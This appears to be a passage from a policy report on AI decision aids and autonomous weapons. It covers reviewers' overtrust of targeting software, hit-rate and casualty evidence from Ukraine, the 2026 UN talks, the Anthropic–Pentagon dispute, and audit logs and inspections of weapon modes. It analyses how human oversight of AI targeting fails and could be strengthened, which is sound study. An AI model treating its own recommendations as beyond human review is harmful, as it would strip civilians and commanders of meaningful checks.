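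More time helps only if reviewers can use it to learn something. Holbrook's participants could look at the unmarked image for as long as they liked and still deferred to the robot most of the time, because the image no longer contained the answer. In the nine-country survey, people switched slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both varied the time limit and hid more of the aircraft, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of time. At Minab, reviewers might have saved the school if they had spent an extra hour obtaining and studying a recent satellite picture, but more time with the old file would probably have changed nothing.

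Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Their evidence is an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. The idea is plausible for targeting, but it would reduce the time savings that lead armed forces to buy decision aids. It also works only if reviewers have enough raw information to judge without the machine.

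Displaying uncertainty has produced mixed results. A general warning did little for Holbrook's participants, who knew that the robot was fallible. The Israeli personnel responded to more specific information, and *Black Box Warfare* reports in its abstract that explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of recommendations. The explanations also made participants less reluctant to follow the software, which helps when the software is right, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation could lower *c*. Kahn and colleagues note that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

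The reported alerts before the Minab strike also suggest that a warning offers little protection if hurried staff can dismiss it. The platform could instead block a target until someone had confirmed it with a recent image. This would delay some valid strikes, and commanders would need a way to override the block in an emergency, but the platform would record who overrode it and why.

An independent second review is the safeguard with the clearest rationale, but none of these experiments tested one. Suppose each of two reviewers catches half of the 100 wrong recommendations. If they work from separate evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, only 25 get through instead of 50. If both consult the same outdated database, the second reviewer may catch nothing that the first one missed. A second review can also reject more valid targets. If either reviewer can reject a target and each independently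 rejects 5% of the 900 valid ones by mistake, the force loses about 88 valid targets instead of 45.

After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compared every target with recent imagery could have detected the school's new walls, and fatigue would not affect it after the first few hundred targets. But it would need different records from Maven's to avoid repeating Maven's mistake.

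Armed forces could find out which of these remedies work by measuring *c* and *f* among their own staff. They could insert recommendations they know to be wrong into training exercises, much as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans to test screeners. The exercises would also have to include valid targets, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

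## Whether these systems multiply force and save lives

An armed force might accept software whose errors reviewers sometimes miss if it let fewer people do the work or kept soldiers alive. Software can produce these gains by advising people or by acting independently. A remote-controlled machine can produce them without doing either, because it lets the person making the decisions work somewhere safer. Only gains from independent action are evidence for giving weapons more independence.

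### Maven and the targeting cell of 2003

The best-known manpower figure comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven to practise finding and striking targets in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a paper for the research centre CSET, reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in American military history.

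Without Maven, soldiers collect the data, ask for permission and match weapons to targets by hand. The units that coordinate artillery also cannot easily get satellite images. Maven does much of this work but leaves the decisions to people, so the saving came from advice and faster paperwork.

The comparison is too loose to support the apparent hundredfold saving in staff. Probasco's team interviewed people from the corps, the Pentagon and the companies involved, and watched one exercise in June 2023. Their paper, which is about how the army developed Maven, does not explain how anyone measured the two cells' performance or decided whom to count as staff. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, while the corps fired at practice targets. Twenty years of improvements in satellites and communications probably account for some of the difference.

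The figure of 20 also leaves out the people who maintain the software. At least 21 companies worked on Maven, and developers revised it in 90-day cycles. When a change in the weather made one algorithm less accurate, soldiers went back to the developers to improve it. But even if another 180 people supported each cell, the corps would have needed only a tenth of the 2003 staff. The saving is probably large, but its exact size is unknown.

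These systems could multiply force partly by reducing the time people spend reviewing each decision. Army leaders hope that units using Maven will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If only five of them reviewed targets while the others chose weapons and dealt with the firing units, the review time would be 18 seconds per decision.

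### The people behind unmanned systems

An "unmanned" aircraft has nobody on board, but the operators, analysts and maintenance crews on the ground limit how many people it saves.

A better autopilot for Ukraine's Lyutyi, a long-range attack drone, would save the operator time but would not reduce the work of planning each mission. According to CSIS, the drone can fly some of its route alone, but a person usually steers the final approach. One operator described receiving a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission, with minute-by-minute instructions, from analysts the operator did not know. The route of such a drone usually has more than 1,000 waypoints, which planners choose to avoid Russian air defences.

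Ground robots need people nearby as well. In *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) report that people steer most of Ukraine's ground robots for at least part of the journey, and that the robots need constant maintenance at the front. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* describes a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a position for 45 days in late 2025. The robot may have spared several soldiers six weeks in a trench, but a crew had to service and reload it every 48 hours, or about 22 times in total.

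Robots that drive themselves can reduce this work. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a ground robot that drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, after soldiers had scanned the route. This freed the crew to watch for mines and Russian drones, but it would reduce the number of people needed only if one crew could look after several robots.

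Software can also let more people do a job. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use a drone's autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while flying a small attack drone by hand takes long practice. An army with few skilled pilots could therefore put more drones in the air, even if each one still needed an operator. This gain comes from software that flies the drone independently but does not choose the target.

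### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

The strongest evidence for the benefits of independent action comes from terminal guidance, in which a drone steers itself through the last part of its flight. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS found that terminal guidance raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. The figures come from interviews, and people from several military organisations and companies agreed on them.

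Two reports from October 2025 give similar results. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites preliminary data from one brigade that used a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, gives a higher starting point.

| Source | Hit rate without guidance | Hit rate with guidance | Improvement |
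|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | 3.5 to 8 times |
| DroneXL | 20% | 80% | 4 times |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% | 1.6 to 2.7 times |

The sources agree on how often guided drones succeed but not on how often unguided ones do, probably because pilots vary so much in skill. Operators told CSIS that most small-drone missions succeed only 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. If guidance brings everyone to about 75%, it makes an ordinary pilot about six times as effective and an expert about twice as effective.

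The agreement on 70–80% is weaker evidence than it appears because the sources overlap. CSIS interviewed the founder of The Fourth Law, a company that gains if armies believe the figures. Soldiers have less reason to exaggerate a product's performance, but none of these sources gives a full record of launches and hits that an outsider could check.

The first guided drones may also have had unusually good conditions. Ukraine began by buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of its drones that year, and commanders probably gave them to capable units and used them against suitable targets. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Results might be worse when beginners are flying hundreds of thousands of them.

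A "hit" can also mean different things. Drone operators told CSIS that current systems strike within a "reasonable impact radius", so a guided drone will probably hit a tank but may miss its weakest point. Manufacturers told CSIS that one widely used system could hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says in its subtitle that AI drones "can't hit moving trucks yet". Kostiuk and colleagues partly support the manufacturers, reporting that even modest aiming software raised hit rates against moving vehicles in 2024, but they do not give a percentage.

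Success rates also change as the enemy adapts. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes "a long and steep decline" in the effectiveness of the FP-1, one of Ukraine's main long-range drones, before signs of recovery in 2026. Small drones are a different kind of weapon, but a hit rate from early 2025 may be out of date for them too.

Guidance would be worth buying even if these figures were badly exaggerated. DroneXL reports that The Fourth Law's module costs about $70 and adds 10–20% to the cost of a drone. If an unguided drone costs 100 units and hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about 667 units. With guidance, the drone costs 115 units and hits 75% of the time, so each hit costs about 153. For an expert whose hit rate rises from 40% to 80%, the cost per hit falls from 250 units to 144. Guidance that adds 20% to the price lowers the cost per hit if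 it produces more than 20% more hits per drone.

An operator still confirms each target before the software takes over, so none of this is evidence about letting weapons choose their own targets. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls what exists now "task-level autonomy", such as tracking a target or steering towards it. Testing weapons that choose their own targets would require comparing how often software and people choose the wrong ones.

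### Supply and evacuation by robot

Near the front in Ukraine, carrying water to a trench can be as dangerous as fighting in it. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a zone 20 to 30 kilometres deep in which drones detect and attack almost anything that moves, and estimate that drones caused more than 70% of front-line casualties in 2025. Ukrainian units increasingly use ground robots to carry food and ammunition through this zone and bring wounded soldiers back.

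Ukraine's defence ministry counted 203,019 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots from January to November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly figure rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November. Units log each mission in the DELTA battlefield system, and specialists at Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation cluster, verify it. Brave1 also promotes ground robots, so it has a stake in the results.

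War on the Rocks reports that robots make up to 90% of deliveries in one Ukrainian regiment. The 3rd Assault Brigade increased its robot deliveries from 30 tons a month in January 2025 to 300 tons a month one year later, and says that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. h.ua's *Наземні роботи виконали понад 200 тисяч фронтових місій* (2026), a digest of Ukrainian news, reports that the National Guard's robots had evacuated 499 soldiers and moved almost 6,200 tonnes of cargo.

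These robots have almost certainly saved lives. Robert Tollast, a researcher at RUSI, says in its *‘Robots don’t bleed’* that they are "regularly saving the lives of soldiers" in evacuation, resupply and mine clearance. But the gain comes mainly from remote control. Independent driving helps when the radio link fails, and Kostiuk and colleagues consider such failures the main constraint on ground robots.

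### Whether anyone has measured the casualties avoided

No public study appears to have measured how many casualties the robots prevent. Ukraine's General Staff claims that robots have reduced personnel casualties by up to 30%, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. That figure is a best case, and it means little without knowing which units it covers and how many casualties they would have suffered without robots.

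The number of missions cannot answer the question either. Suppose that each robot mission replaces *s* trips by people, and that replacing a trip prevents *d* casualties on average, after subtracting any casualties among the robot's own crew. The number of casualties avoided is then

missions × *s* × *d*.

The count of 31,769 robot missions in November is consistent with very different numbers of casualties prevented, as two sets of invented rates show. If each mission replaced half a human trip and each avoided trip prevented 0.01 casualties, the robots prevented about 159 casualties. If each mission replaced a tenth of a trip and each avoided trip prevented 0.002 casualties, they prevented about six.

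There are good reasons to think *s* is below one. War on the Rocks notes that robots let units send supplies in smaller loads over several routes, so it may take several robots to replace one truck. Robots also sometimes need rescuing. A photograph published by UNITED24 Media shows soldiers helping a robot that had driven onto sandy ground near Kramatorsk in November 2026. But a robot may also fetch a wounded soldier whom no stretcher team could have reached, and a count of replaced trips would not include the life saved.

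War on the Rocks names hours of human exposure avoided as the main measure of success. Units could fairly easily record how long each journey would have kept people in the open. To estimate lives saved, they would also need casualty rates for similar journeys without robots. An army could compare brigades in the same sector that received robots at different times, because comparing one year with the next would mix the effect of the robots with that of the growing number of enemy drones.

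Enemy attacks on the robots can also take the benefit away. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports Ukraine's claim that such losses are forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply again. Wartime counts are hard to rely on, however. Ukraine's General Staff lists only 3,213 Russian ground robots since 2022, while the other official count gives more than 4,000 for 2026 alone. The two counts may use different definitions, such as hitting a robot and destroying it.

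### Robots in assaults

Attacks by robots have had mixed results. In December 2024, Ukraine sent dozens of ground robots and small drones, without infantry, against Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi. CSIS reports that the attack destroyed the positions but that people operated the robots by remote control throughout. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that robots and drones alone had captured a Russian position. According to Army Recognition, Ukraine reported no casualties of its own.

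A larger attack failed that autumn when Russian drones defeated the robots, Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Ukraine lost the machines, but using them still saved lives if it would otherwise have sent infantry. If commanders would not have risked soldiers on that attack, the robots saved nobody but made an extra attack possible.

Most analysts do not expect robots to replace infantry soon. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) argues that ground robots will have their greatest effect in supporting roles for the foreseeable future. The Lowy Institute notes that Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and hold ground. A manufacturer quoted by CEPA estimates that Ukraine would need 150,000 to 200,000 ground robots a year to replace most soldiers in front-line positions. The manufacturer has a commercial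 interest in selling robots, but the estimate also reflects how quickly they are destroyed at the front.

These assaults provide little evidence for autonomous weapons. Kostiuk and colleagues found that AI on Ukrainian ground robots helped with tasks such as tracking targets and driving after a loss of communications, but it did not attack people or vehicles independently. The robots kept soldiers out of danger mainly because their operators were somewhere else.

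### Harm per strike and the number of strikes

The total harm to civilians depends on the average harm per strike and the number of strikes. Supporters of AI-assisted weapons usually emphasise that precision reduces the harm per strike. Critics reply that there will be more strikes if attacks become cheaper, faster and safer for the attacker.

Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes a month and kills an average of 0.2 civilians per strike, or 20 a month. New software halves civilian deaths per strike to 0.1 but allows 300 strikes a month. The total rises by half, to 30 civilians a month.

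| Harm per strike | Number of strikes | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Half | The same | Falls by half |
| Half | Double | Stays the same |
| Half | Triple | Rises by half |
| A quarter | Triple | Falls by a quarter |

If harm per strike falls to a fraction *k* of its old level, total harm still rises when the number of strikes grows by more than a factor of 1/*k*. A force that reports only harm per strike could therefore show steady improvement while killing more civilians every month.

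Total harm also depends on how long the war lasts. If tripling the monthly number of strikes halved the length of the war, and harm per strike also halved, total harm would be three quarters of what it would have been. Supporters of faster targeting can reasonably make this argument, but they have to show that the extra strikes shorten the war. The RUSI researchers doubted whether fast targeting had brought strategic victory in Gaza or Iran, which is a reason not to assume that extra strikes shorten wars.

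There is some evidence that harm per strike can fall. CSIS reports that units with guided drones often need one or two per target instead of eight or nine, so fewer drones should miss and crash elsewhere. But accurate steering protects civilians only if the target is what the operator thinks it is, which was not true of the school in Minab.

The number of strikes can be very high. Jean-Marc Rickli says in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran. StrategyPage's *Record Ukrainian Drone Attacks In June* (2026), a less reliable source, claims that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 Russian targets in June 2026. Many of those would have been soldiers and vehicles at the front, where few civilians remain, so the two figures imply very different risks to civilians.

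A high number of strikes does not show how many of them AI made possible. A program that finds more targets increases the number of strikes only if the force has weapons to fire at them. An air force short of missiles might use better software to choose its targets more carefully, while one with plenty of missiles and too few analysts would probably attack more. Cheap drones make the second situation more common, because they remove much of the shortage of weapons while software removes the shortage of targets. If so, decision aids contribute to the growth in strikes at least as much as autonomous weapons do.

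Measuring the harm requires records that some armed forces do not keep. In an April 2026 summary of a review it commissioned, the UK Ministry of Defence said its duty to protect civilians was built into how it plans and conducts operations. But according to Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, the review found that Britain's systems for tracking and investigating civilian harm were missing, disused, outdated or too small for future wars. The ministry will not publish the full study.

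Britain's Ministry of Defence is buying software to find targets faster. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that 26 companies received four-year contracts under Project ASGARD in January 2026, and that critics say faster targeting will "inevitably" mean more civilian casualties. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) links Britain's plans to the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Casualties need not rise if the harm per strike falls faster than the number of strikes grows, but the ministry will not be able to show that this has happened unless Britain can count the civilians its strikes harm.

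### Whether lower risk makes leaders readier to use force

The number of strikes also depends on political leaders. A president who would refuse an operation for fear of news coverage of soldiers' deaths may approve it if only drones are at risk. If so, technology that saves soldiers in each operation could lead to more operations and more deaths on the other side.

The size of this effect depends on why leaders refuse operations. For example, a president might consider ten operations and approve two. If the president rejects six of the others only because soldiers might die, drones could raise the number approved to eight. If the president rejects those six because they would be illegal or might start a larger war, and only the remaining two because of the danger to soldiers, the number would rise to four.

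Drone Wars UK's *Trump attacks Venezuela* argues that drone warfare helped prepare the way for American strikes on small boats in 2025 and then for the attack on Venezuela. The campaign group points out that the US named its operation against drug trafficking after an earlier navy project, Southern Spear, which used robotic systems. But the navy's announcement of that project described detecting and monitoring traffickers, not attacking them. Small boats also pose little danger to crewed aircraft, so fear of losing pilots was probably not the main reason the US had not carried out such strikes before.

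The Australian Army Research Centre says that drones can deliver lethal force at a cost that disrupts the usual economics of war and at no risk to the operator. The claim about risk is roughly true of an operator on another continent, but not of Ukrainian drone operators, who told CSIS that they work under the threat of detection and counterattack.

Lower risk could also make leaders more restrained. A government might choose a single drone strike where it would once have sent troops, or decide not to retaliate for a lost drone because nobody died. Drones could therefore increase the number of small operations while reducing the number that grow into large ones.

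Remote control accounts for most of this effect, since it keeps the operator away from the fighting. Autonomy would add to it mainly where jamming makes remote control impossible or a shortage of operators limits how many attacks a country can make. A decision aid could have a separate effect if it predicted few civilian deaths and a leader believed the prediction.

Examples such as Venezuela cannot settle the dispute, because nobody knows what the leader would have done without drones. Comparing how often countries used force before and after they acquired drones would be more informative, but governments that expect to fight are more likely to buy drones. A rise in strikes after the purchase might therefore reflect an earlier decision to fight.

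## Whether the boundary can be written into rules and checked

Rules could restrain leaders who find force less risky to use, but only if people can agree on the wording and detect violations. In 2026, states tried to define autonomous weapons in UN talks, and the American AI company Anthropic tried to use a contract to keep its language model out of such weapons. States also have an older treaty duty to review the legality of new weapons.

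### The definition in the UN talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and five protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft "elements" of a future agreement. It adopted them on 4 September 2026, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records. The elements cover a definition, humanitarian law, human judgment and control, ways to reduce risk, and accountability, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a later preparatory meeting.

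Shortly before the group adopted the definition, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how the group understood it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing. The group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or main function but did not adopt them.

Because a Patriot battery has a built-in automatic mode, it is probably an autonomous weapon under both this reading and the US directive's rule for senior approval, even when its crew approves every shot.

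The definition also has an exception for a "specific group of targets", much like the US directive's "specific target group". In den Bosch explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have chosen the specific group, not just a class of targets. Because the definition is about capability, a munition that can look for any tank of a certain model would probably count as autonomous even when an officer had marked its targets.

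Software that only recommends targets is outside the definition because it does not attack anything. But if the software can send its top recommendation straight to a launcher and the approval step is optional, the software and launcher together arguably meet the definition. This would be so even if every officer so far had kept the approval step, because the system could attack without a person.

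### What the group deleted

The group adopted a weaker text than the one it had been discussing. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a fuller Xinhua summary of the same report by Tan (2026), lists these as requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

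The third of these was the closest the talks came to a rule about decision aids. It could have meant that a person must check each target, which would have ruled out weapons that choose targets after launch. It could also have meant that a person must check the target list or description loaded into a weapon before launch, which many autonomous weapons could satisfy. It is unclear from the summary which the drafters meant.

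The Post's sources said the changes came on the last day, in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off and no civil society observers present. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained about the deletion of important paragraphs and late changes by "a few delegations". Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control.

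The American delegation gave a more favourable account. It praised the group for agreeing on a definition, which had "long eluded us", and for explaining how human judgment and control help states comply with the law. These are real achievements, because states had argued over the definition for a decade. But the definition only determines which weapons the other elements apply to, and the late deletions reduced what those elements would require.

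### The Review Conference of November 2026

At a Review Conference scheduled for 16–20 November in Geneva, the CCW's member states then had to decide what to do with the elements. They disagreed mainly on whether the next step should be a binding treaty.

| What they wanted | States |
|---|---|
| Negotiations on a binding agreement | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama, South Africa, Switzerland |
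| Preferably negotiations, but a compromise if necessary | France |
| Further work that all members could accept | China, India, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| No new binding rules, at least for now | Russia, Turkey, United States |

Supporters of a treaty argued that more discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Austria said that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. The ICRC (2026) wanted negotiations in 2027. It also wanted the elements to include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, while a farmhouse becomes a military objective only if someone uses it for military purposes, and that use would be harder to identify with software.

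Russia replied that existing law covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms and suggested that states exchange information about how they apply the law. India wanted more time and warned against stigmatising new technology.

A treaty had wide support, but the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements. During the conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In October, 163 countries had voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Løvold's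 *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

Before the conference, seven of the treaty's supporters proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, while Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. A second article by Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how Schialer's proposal was weakened. By Friday afternoon, states were discussing a "framework protocol". Later they discussed an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

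The expert group has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. States will decide only after it is drafted whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.

Løvold favours a treaty and considers the outcome a defeat. The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than it seemed during the night's arguments, since Russia or the United States could also have blocked the final text of a negotiated protocol. Deleting the mention of prohibitions probably matters more, because treaty supporters can no longer cite the mandate to insist that the draft contain some.

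States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which neither Russia nor the United States has joined. A separate treaty could set stricter rules, but mostly for countries that already accept them. For this reason, South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving the subject out of the CCW.

### Three options for decision aids

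The new mandate covers autonomous weapons, so decision aids still have no UN negotiations of their own. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options.

One option is to bring decision aids into the existing talks. Diplomats there already know the problems of human control, and using the same forum would take little extra effort. But they have deliberately avoided tying the talks to any particular technology, while concerns about decision aids largely involve AI and the data behind it. Decision aids also do much more than help with targeting. The expert group could cover only those closest to weapons, or spread its limited meeting days across everything from target lists to supply planning.

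Another option is a separate process, for example in the UN General Assembly or at the international REAIM summits on responsible military AI. It could draw on what hospitals and police forces have learned about AI, and deal with surveillance and privacy as well as attacks. It would need new experts and money, as well as time to agree on its subject. It could also produce rules that contradict those for autonomous weapons.

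States could instead rely only on general rules for military AI to cover decision aids. These rules would be flexible but probably too general to specify, for instance, what a reviewer must see before approving a target.

Suppose one program lists likely rocket launchers and a drone attacks whatever is on the list. If the two have separate rules, the program's rules might require analysts to check the list, and the drone's rules might limit its search area. If each set is written on the assumption that the other covers the handoff from program to drone, nobody has to ask whether a person approves it. A single process for both would make this gap easier to notice.

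Blanchard and Bruun think the facts could justify any of the three options, and they recommend that states consider a dedicated process. The events of 2026 strengthen the case for one outside the CCW. In September, some states removed a clause on human review of AI-identified targets, and they could also block attempts to bring target-recommending software into the same talks. A General Assembly process can go ahead by majority vote, although the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states.

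### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can try to set a boundary without waiting for an international agreement. During contract negotiations in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its model Claude to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that this angered Defense Secretary Hegseth, who held that the Pentagon alone decides how it uses the AI it buys.

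Neither Anthropic's position nor the Pentagon's ruled out decision aids. Anthropic's condition concerned weapons that act autonomously, so as written it did not stop an officer from using Claude to sort intelligence or compare targets. Both positions would therefore have allowed Claude's reported role in Maven during the war with Iran, provided that people approved the targets.

The two sides differed over autonomous weapons that the Pentagon might approve. US policy allows such weapons if they pass the required reviews. Under Hegseth's principle, the department could use Claude in a weapon that passed, but Anthropic's condition would still have prohibited it.

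There are reasonable arguments for and against letting developers limit how armies use their models. A government is accountable for its wars in a way that a company is not, and an army whose suppliers each set different conditions might not know in a crisis which of its tools it may use. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and manufacturers of other products often refuse to approve uses they consider unsafe. A contract can also take effect in months, whereas the UN talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than a decade.

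The word "govern" would have been hard to apply. Suppose Claude ranks nine trucks and an officer picks one for a drone to attack. Claude is advising a person. If the army later replaces the officer's approval with a countdown, the same ranking determines which truck the drone attacks unless somebody objects. Claude is doing the same task, but it now arguably governs an autonomous weapon. The company would have to know about a setting in another firm's product to notice that the customer had crossed the boundary.

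Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Klare says essentially barred it from federal contracts. The dispute went to federal court and was still there in September, when many federal agencies continued to use Claude in some capacity.

The government then tried to prevent similar disputes. NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum that also ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive, allows the government to end contracts with suppliers that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy. Klare reads this as a mandate to end AI programmes with corporate conditions that the government has not authorised. The quoted wording is narrower, because stating one condition openly during negotiations is not obviously a repeated pattern. But suppliers that want to keep their contracts still have good reason to avoid setting such conditions.

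The memorandum prohibits unauthorised or unlawful surveillance of US citizens, which overlaps with one of Anthropic's two conditions, and requires rigorous testing of AI systems. The government set these limits and can change them. A supplier's condition would be harder for the government to change alone, but if another company offers a similar model without the condition, the Pentagon can buy that one instead.

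### Legal reviews of software that only recommends

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether a new weapon, "means" or "method" of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Autonomous weapons clearly need such a review. Blanchard and Bruun note that states and experts have not yet systematically worked out how far this duty extends to decision aids.

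The ICRC's recommendation to review decision aids would cover many of them, because it treats an aid built into a weapon as a means of warfare and an aid that influences how forces use a weapon as a method of warfare. In the orchard example, software in the artillery's fire-control computer would be a means, while a separate program that ranks trucks for the same guns would be a method, even if it runs in an office hundreds of kilometres away.

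Maps, weather forecasts and ammunition records also influence how forces use weapons, so the rules would need a way to exclude them. A workable test might be whether the software's output names a particular person or object to attack, or estimates the harm an attack would cause. Both outputs feed directly into judgments that the law requires, and a weather forecast does not. The test would miss some influential software, such as a program that hides most of the trucks from the analyst before the ranking starts, so states would need to include filtering in the test.

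Reviewers of a decision aid would also have to approve the software together with the conditions of its use, such as who checks the output, against what evidence and for how long. The same target list might be lawful to use if someone spends ten minutes checking each target, but reckless to use if they spend 20 seconds.

The September elements include a paragraph on legal reviews, but states disagree about how binding it is. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, told the UN expert group that each state would review weapons according to its own obligations. The United States is not a party either, but its policy requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Article 36 of the protocol doesn't oblige states to publish their reviews, so outsiders often can't tell how a government has applied it.

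### Whether an update needs a new review

France and the United States told the preparatory meeting that the expert group had not settled when states should review a weapon again after modifying it. France also wanted more work on limiting a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission.

A rule requiring a new review for every software update would be impractical. If developers retrained a launcher detector every week and each review took three weeks, a legal team reviewing one version at a time would finish about 17 of the year's 52 versions. The rule would also miss some of the most important changes, because these don't require new code.

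| Change | New code? | Effect on the human role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a display fault | Yes | None |
| Retrain the detector on recent images | Yes | None directly, but its errors may change |
| Connect the target list to a drone | A little | May remove the choice of target |
| Replace approval with a veto | No, if the mode exists | An attack no longer needs a yes |
| Cut checking time from two minutes to 20 seconds | No | Approval may become a formality |

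A better rule would require a new review when a change affects who chooses the target, what kinds of target the system can attack, or how much checking people can do. Retraining could have a lighter procedure, in which engineers test each new version on a standard set of images and refer it to the lawyers if its errors exceed an agreed limit. The test images would need regular replacement, or the software might end up doing well on them and badly on new ones.

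States could also review every built-in mode at the start, which fits the UN definition's focus on capability. A Patriot crew could then switch to automatic mode without consulting lawyers, because the original review would have specified when it may do so. Someone would still have to check whether the crew had met those conditions.

### Why a setting is hard to check

Inspectors can't check a weapon's mode the way they count missiles or tanks. An army can't make missiles or tanks disappear when inspectors arrive, but a crew can switch a weapon from veto back to approval in seconds, and it looks the same in both modes.

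Suppose a share *p* of an army's weapons are in a forbidden mode and inspectors check *n* weapons at random. Their chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 5% of weapons are in the forbidden mode, 20 inspections have a 64% chance of finding one, and 59 have a 95% chance. These odds hold only if the inspectors arrive without warning. If crews have a few minutes' notice, they can switch every weapon out of that mode for the length of the visit, and the number of inspections makes no difference.

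If a treaty defined autonomous weapons by capability, inspectors would have to examine a weapon's software to learn which modes it had, but they would not need to know which mode was on. Turkey told the expert group that the elements should not require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, and other arms makers would probably object too. An enemy could use source code to learn how to deceive a weapon's target recognition.

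A capability test also doesn't show whether anyone followed the rules for using a weapon. If a treaty allowed automatic mode against missiles but not against aircraft with people aboard, it would cover every Patriot, but inspectors would still need to know what each crew had done.

### Logs of human decisions

The most useful record would come from the system itself. Blanchard and Bruun include audit trails among the measures that suit both autonomous weapons and decision aids. For each attack, a log could record the software version, the mode, the recommendation, the evidence on the screen, who approved it and how long they took.

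Such a log would preserve facts that an investigator couldn't learn by examining the weapon from the outside. If it recorded that an officer approved a target three seconds after it appeared and never opened the picture, the investigator would have good evidence that the approval was a formality. A longer gap would prove less, since the officer might have been looking at the picture or doing something else.

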